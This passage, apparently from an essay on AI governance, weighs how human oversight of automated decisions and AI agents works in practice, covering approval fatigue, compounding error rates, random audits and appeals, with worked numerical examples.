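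Lumbroso proposes that each important decision should come with a statement of what would have changed it, in a form that someone else can test. A loan officer might write that an applicant's income was undocumented and that three months of payslips would have led to approval. An auditor could then check whether the officer approved applicants who had supplied payslips. This is better than a general justification because the test can show that a stated condition is false. But Lumbroso's examples come mostly from his own software projects, and he presents them as illustrations, not as evidence that the method improves decisions.

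*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends random audits of how officials respond to AI, and treats a reviewer who never overrides the system as evidence that oversight is not meaningful. The strength of that evidence depends on how many cases the reviewer has seen. A machine that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 37% chance of making no errors in 100 cases, and even a perfect reviewer would then have nothing to override.

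A better test is to change what reviewers see. An organisation could withhold the AI's recommendation in some cases. It could also randomise which of two equally defensible options the AI recommends, as Anthropic's researchers did. Both tests measure the AI's influence without relying on anyone's account of it.

### Approving an agent's every step

An agent that edits files, sends messages and spends money gives its overseer much more to check than a single score does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that current agents make oversight harder and weaken the people who do it.

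Agents often ask for permission as they work, and users who approve one request after another stop reading them closely. The agent's plans, reasoning and tool use produce more text than anyone can follow. Users lose practice, a problem Bainbridge warned of in earlier automation. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, in which careless approvals become training data and train the next agent to treat such mistakes as acceptable.

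Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent takes 50 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 40%

A user who catches 40% of the errors reduces this to about 26%. If the user tires from approving 50 requests and catches only 10%, it is 36%, hardly better than no oversight.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to interrupt users at a few well-chosen points and help them regain an overview of what the agent has done. They also want employers to rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue and give them enough practice to keep their skills. These proposals are sensible, but the paper bases them on earlier research and does not test them. It may also overstate how much some loss of skill matters. For many tasks, the important check is whether the program works, and a user who can no longer write the code may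 still be able to test that.

### Testing, audits and appeals instead of individual review

If reviewing every case adds more errors than it removes, an organisation could instead test the system before use, audit random samples of its decisions, and have people decide appeals. Green's proposal to require agencies to justify an algorithm in advance fits this approach well, because it focuses scrutiny on the choice of system.

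Decisions that people appeal are more likely to be wrong than those checked in routine review, and appeals bring new information from the person affected. In the earlier example, the machine gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong. Suppose that all 500 errors are wrongful refusals, and that half of the people wrongly refused appeal, along with 190 whom the machine rightly refused. With the appellants' evidence, the reviewer recognises 80% of the errors appealed but wrongly grants 3% of the other appeals. The reviewer then corrects 200 errors, as many as by checking all 10,000 decisions, and adds about six new errors instead of 285.

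The result depends heavily on how many people appeal. If only 5% of those wrongly refused appeal, roughly the rate Cigna expected for PxDx, the reviewer corrects 20 errors and leaves 480. An organisation that relies on appeals therefore has to tell people why it refused them and make appealing easy, though it may save money by doing neither.

Random audits can find errors that nobody appeals, including benefits wrongly granted. But if 500 of 10,000 decisions were wrong, a random audit of 500 files would find only about 25 of those errors. Most of the people affected would get no correction unless the audit led the organisation to reopen similar cases.

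This approach suits reversible decisions about people who know a decision has been made. A loan applicant can appeal a refusal within weeks. A patient whose scan the software wrongly cleared has no reason to appeal until the cancer causes symptoms, and nobody can appeal a missile strike in time. In such cases someone has to check before the harm happens, which is worthwhile only if that person can catch enough of the machine's errors.
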